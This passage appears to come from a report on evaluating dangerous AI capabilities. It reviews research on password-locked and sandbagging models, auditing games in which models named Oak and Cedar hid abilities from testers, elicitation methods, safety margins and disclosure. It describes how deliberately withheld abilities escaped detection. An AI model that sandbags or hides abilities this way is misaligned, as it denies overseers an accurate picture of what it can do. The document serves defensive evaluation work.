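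In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about seven billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They used the password to measure the hidden ability, then tried to recover that ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from.

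Demonstrations from a mediocre model worked less well. The locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude for fine-tuning. Human demonstrations can also fall short, because a model's best methods may differ from a person's. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, cited by Redwood Research, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

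When the researchers could only mark answers right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded answers. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's first attempts were rarely right. One method sampled 640 answers per round, so if one answer in a thousand were right, about half the rounds would contain no correct answer to reinforce. A model that has failed every run of a test may produce just as few correct answers.

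Hidden abilities can be harder to find when the testers don't know which models have them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, two of which withheld abilities, and another team tried to identify those two. The testers classified one model correctly using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. They classified two correctly once they could also train the models.

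Training on one correct demonstration of the right task recovered the full ability of both models that were withholding it. But one of them, Oak, withheld only on a set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks had no effect on those exercises. The testers ran out of time to train on tasks that used tools, so they judged Oak harmless. The researchers found only after the game that one demonstration raised Oak's score on the exercises by 35 points.

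Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so the training must have improved its performance in other ways too. This error is safe for a claim of inability because it makes the model look more capable. But it also makes withholding harder to detect, since some of the harmless models improved as well.

Both withholding models are evidence against Redwood's dilemma. Oak withheld on too few tasks to be noticed. Cedar withheld on many tasks but imitated a real weaker model, so its pattern of successes and failures looked natural. However, the red team had trained both models to deceive, and a model that started withholding by itself might hide it less well.

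*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used a technique called circuit breaking to make password-locked models harder to unlock. Circuit breaking trains a model so that both its internal activity and its answers differ when the password is missing. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, fine-tuning could still recover the hidden abilities, but steering, which alters the internal activity directly, failed on the circuit-broken models.

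In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on those models. Their own method adjusts attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It finds the heads whose links with related heads weaken most when the model withholds an ability, then trains small adjustments to those heads. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, for a base version and one trained to follow instructions.

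| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
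| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

An evaluator who only fine-tuned the locked instruct model would have found a score of about 20%, although five examples in the prompt produced 51%. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' results, but the number of demonstrations may explain much of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

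The best method also varied among models that had only been told to answer wrongly. On one set of questions, five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Evaluators should therefore try several methods and keep the highest score, as they would with harnesses.

Password-locked models may also be too easy a test. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success with easily unlocked models is little evidence that a method will work on more capable ones. They have built models that are harder to unlock.

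### Abilities hidden by an interface

These experiments apply only partly to abilities that an interface hides. A password-locked model can show its full ability through the same prompt and output once it has the password, so the obstacle is in its weights, where training can remove it. But if a harness never shows the model a configuration file, and that file differs from one target to the next, fine-tuning can't supply its contents because the obstacle is outside the weights.

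Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locked models may not indicate what harm a model could do with added tools. Good results on such models therefore support the premise about withholding but provide little evidence about whether the testers' tools match the users'.

The experiments are more relevant when a model has a tool but doesn't know how to use it. A few demonstrations might then teach it the format, much as they unlock a hidden ability. The LessWrong post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* lists training on similar tasks as a bonus, but a commenter argues that it is a key part of adequate safety testing.

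Better tools won't necessarily get a model to show an ability it is withholding, either. The safest test is to train the model on the relevant task inside the best available harness. Oak's testers left out the one kind of training that would have exposed it, which shows why evaluators have to schedule time for this.

### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between a model's test score and the score at which it would count as dangerous. The margin is needed because the test may have missed something and tools may improve. METR has suggested that quantitative research on the gains from post-training improvements could help determine how large the margin should be.

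Suppose the threshold is 50% and the measured score is 30%, a margin of 20 points. A later gain of 8 points, the amount METR once got from improving GPT-4's harness, would bring the score to 38%. A gain of 37 points, which GPT-6 Astra got from a harness that preserved its reasoning and summarised its history, would bring it to 67%.

An evaluator who always allowed for a 37-point gain could clear only models that scored below 13%. It makes more sense to use transcripts of the model's failures to estimate the likely gain. If a model fails 70 tasks on a 100-task test, a 20-point margin covers the likely gain if reviewers trace 8 of those failures to the interface, but not if they trace 37 to it.

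The margin also has to allow for chance. After 30 successes on 100 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 40%. Adding 8 percentage points for better tools gives 48%, just under the threshold.

Developers also need a margin if they use today's test to decide whether to train the next model. They often watch for an early sign, such as the ability to carry out part of an attack, and plan to stop when they see it. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict how much extra training separates the early sign from the dangerous ability, or whether the two will appear together. Testing more often during training reduces this problem, but a margin measured in test points doesn't solve it.

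### When the weights are public

If a new harness makes a model more dangerous, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access, add monitoring or withdraw the model. Redwood Research's plan for repeated testing requires the developer to have this control so that it can act on the results.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall every copy. If later tests find a dangerous ability, the developer can still warn the people who defend networks or screen DNA orders, but it can't undo the release. A more thorough test before release can't fully solve this problem because, as Redwood Research points out, a developer probably can't assemble testers who stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

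A developer could argue that a released model's weights will add little danger because better models will soon replace it. That may well be true, but it concerns what else an attacker could use and doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the case for release depends on the model lacking that ability, the developer should use a much larger margin and have testers fine-tune the model as extensively as outsiders could.

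### What strong testing can support

Because these premises are weak, Barnett and Thiergart say that tests without adequate justification support no conclusion beyond the tests themselves, and that regulators should be able to stop development when the justification falls short. Redwood Research is more permissive in its post, accepting simplifying assumptions in the near term, even from companies that want to keep risk low, if the assumptions are clear and well motivated.

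The strict view is right about vague claims, such as the claim that a model "cannot carry out cyberattacks". This claim specifies no user, tools or end date, so nobody can check its premises. But the premises are stronger in some cases than in others. If a strong team with fine-tuning access and a good harness can't get a model to do something, a novice using the same model through a monitored product is unlikely to manage it next month. Comparisons of capable coding harnesses have also found only small differences, so a new harness is less likely to produce a sudden jump in performance on coding tasks.

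When strong elicitation finds no dangerous ability, the result can support a useful bound on misuse if the users are less capable than the testers, the period is short and the developer keeps control of the weights. It is much weaker evidence about misuse by a state, and weaker still about a capable model that may be hiding abilities or may find its own way to cause harm.

### Wording, disclosure and new tests

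A developer could word a bounded claim like this (the figures are invented):

> In tests that ended on 1 October 2026, model M solved 30 of 100 network-intrusion tasks (95% interval 22–40%). A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, and each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. The testers used separate tasks to choose the best of six harnesses, and fine-tuned the model on similar tasks. Reviewers traced 8 of the 70 failures to the interface. Allowing 8 percentage points for better tools, the developer expects teams of up to ten skilled people with API access, and the same limits on attempts and tokens, to solve fewer than 50% of such tasks before 1 April 2027. This claim does not cover attacks that begin by deceiving staff, or people who have the model's weights.

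A critic can dispute each part of this claim separately, for instance by arguing that an allowance of 8 points is too small. If the model had solved nothing, the developer would need to report the upper limit on its success rate, rather than report that it has no ability.

Readers also need enough detail to judge the premises. Along with the claim, the developer should disclose:

- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were active;
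- the tools, memory policy and budget of every harness, including those that did badly;
- the testers' skills and the hours they spent;
- the reasons for thinking that the harm requires success at these tasks;
- the methods used to look for withholding, with their results;
- the number of runs, how far the failed ones got and why they failed.

Barnett and Thiergart want the justifications reviewed by outside experts and published, except for details that would alert attackers to new methods. Reviewers could see those details in private.

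The claim should lapse on its end date, and some events should trigger a new test sooner. The clearest is a change to the model or product, such as new training, a new tool, longer memory or a higher token limit. A fall in prices should also trigger one, because attackers can then afford more attempts. Other triggers are a public harness that raises scores on similar tasks by more than the safety margin, a new elicitation method that works on comparable models, and a real incident in which the model does something it had appeared unable to do in testing. If someone steals the weights, the developer should treat the claim as void at once, because the claim's assumptions about users and tools no longer hold.
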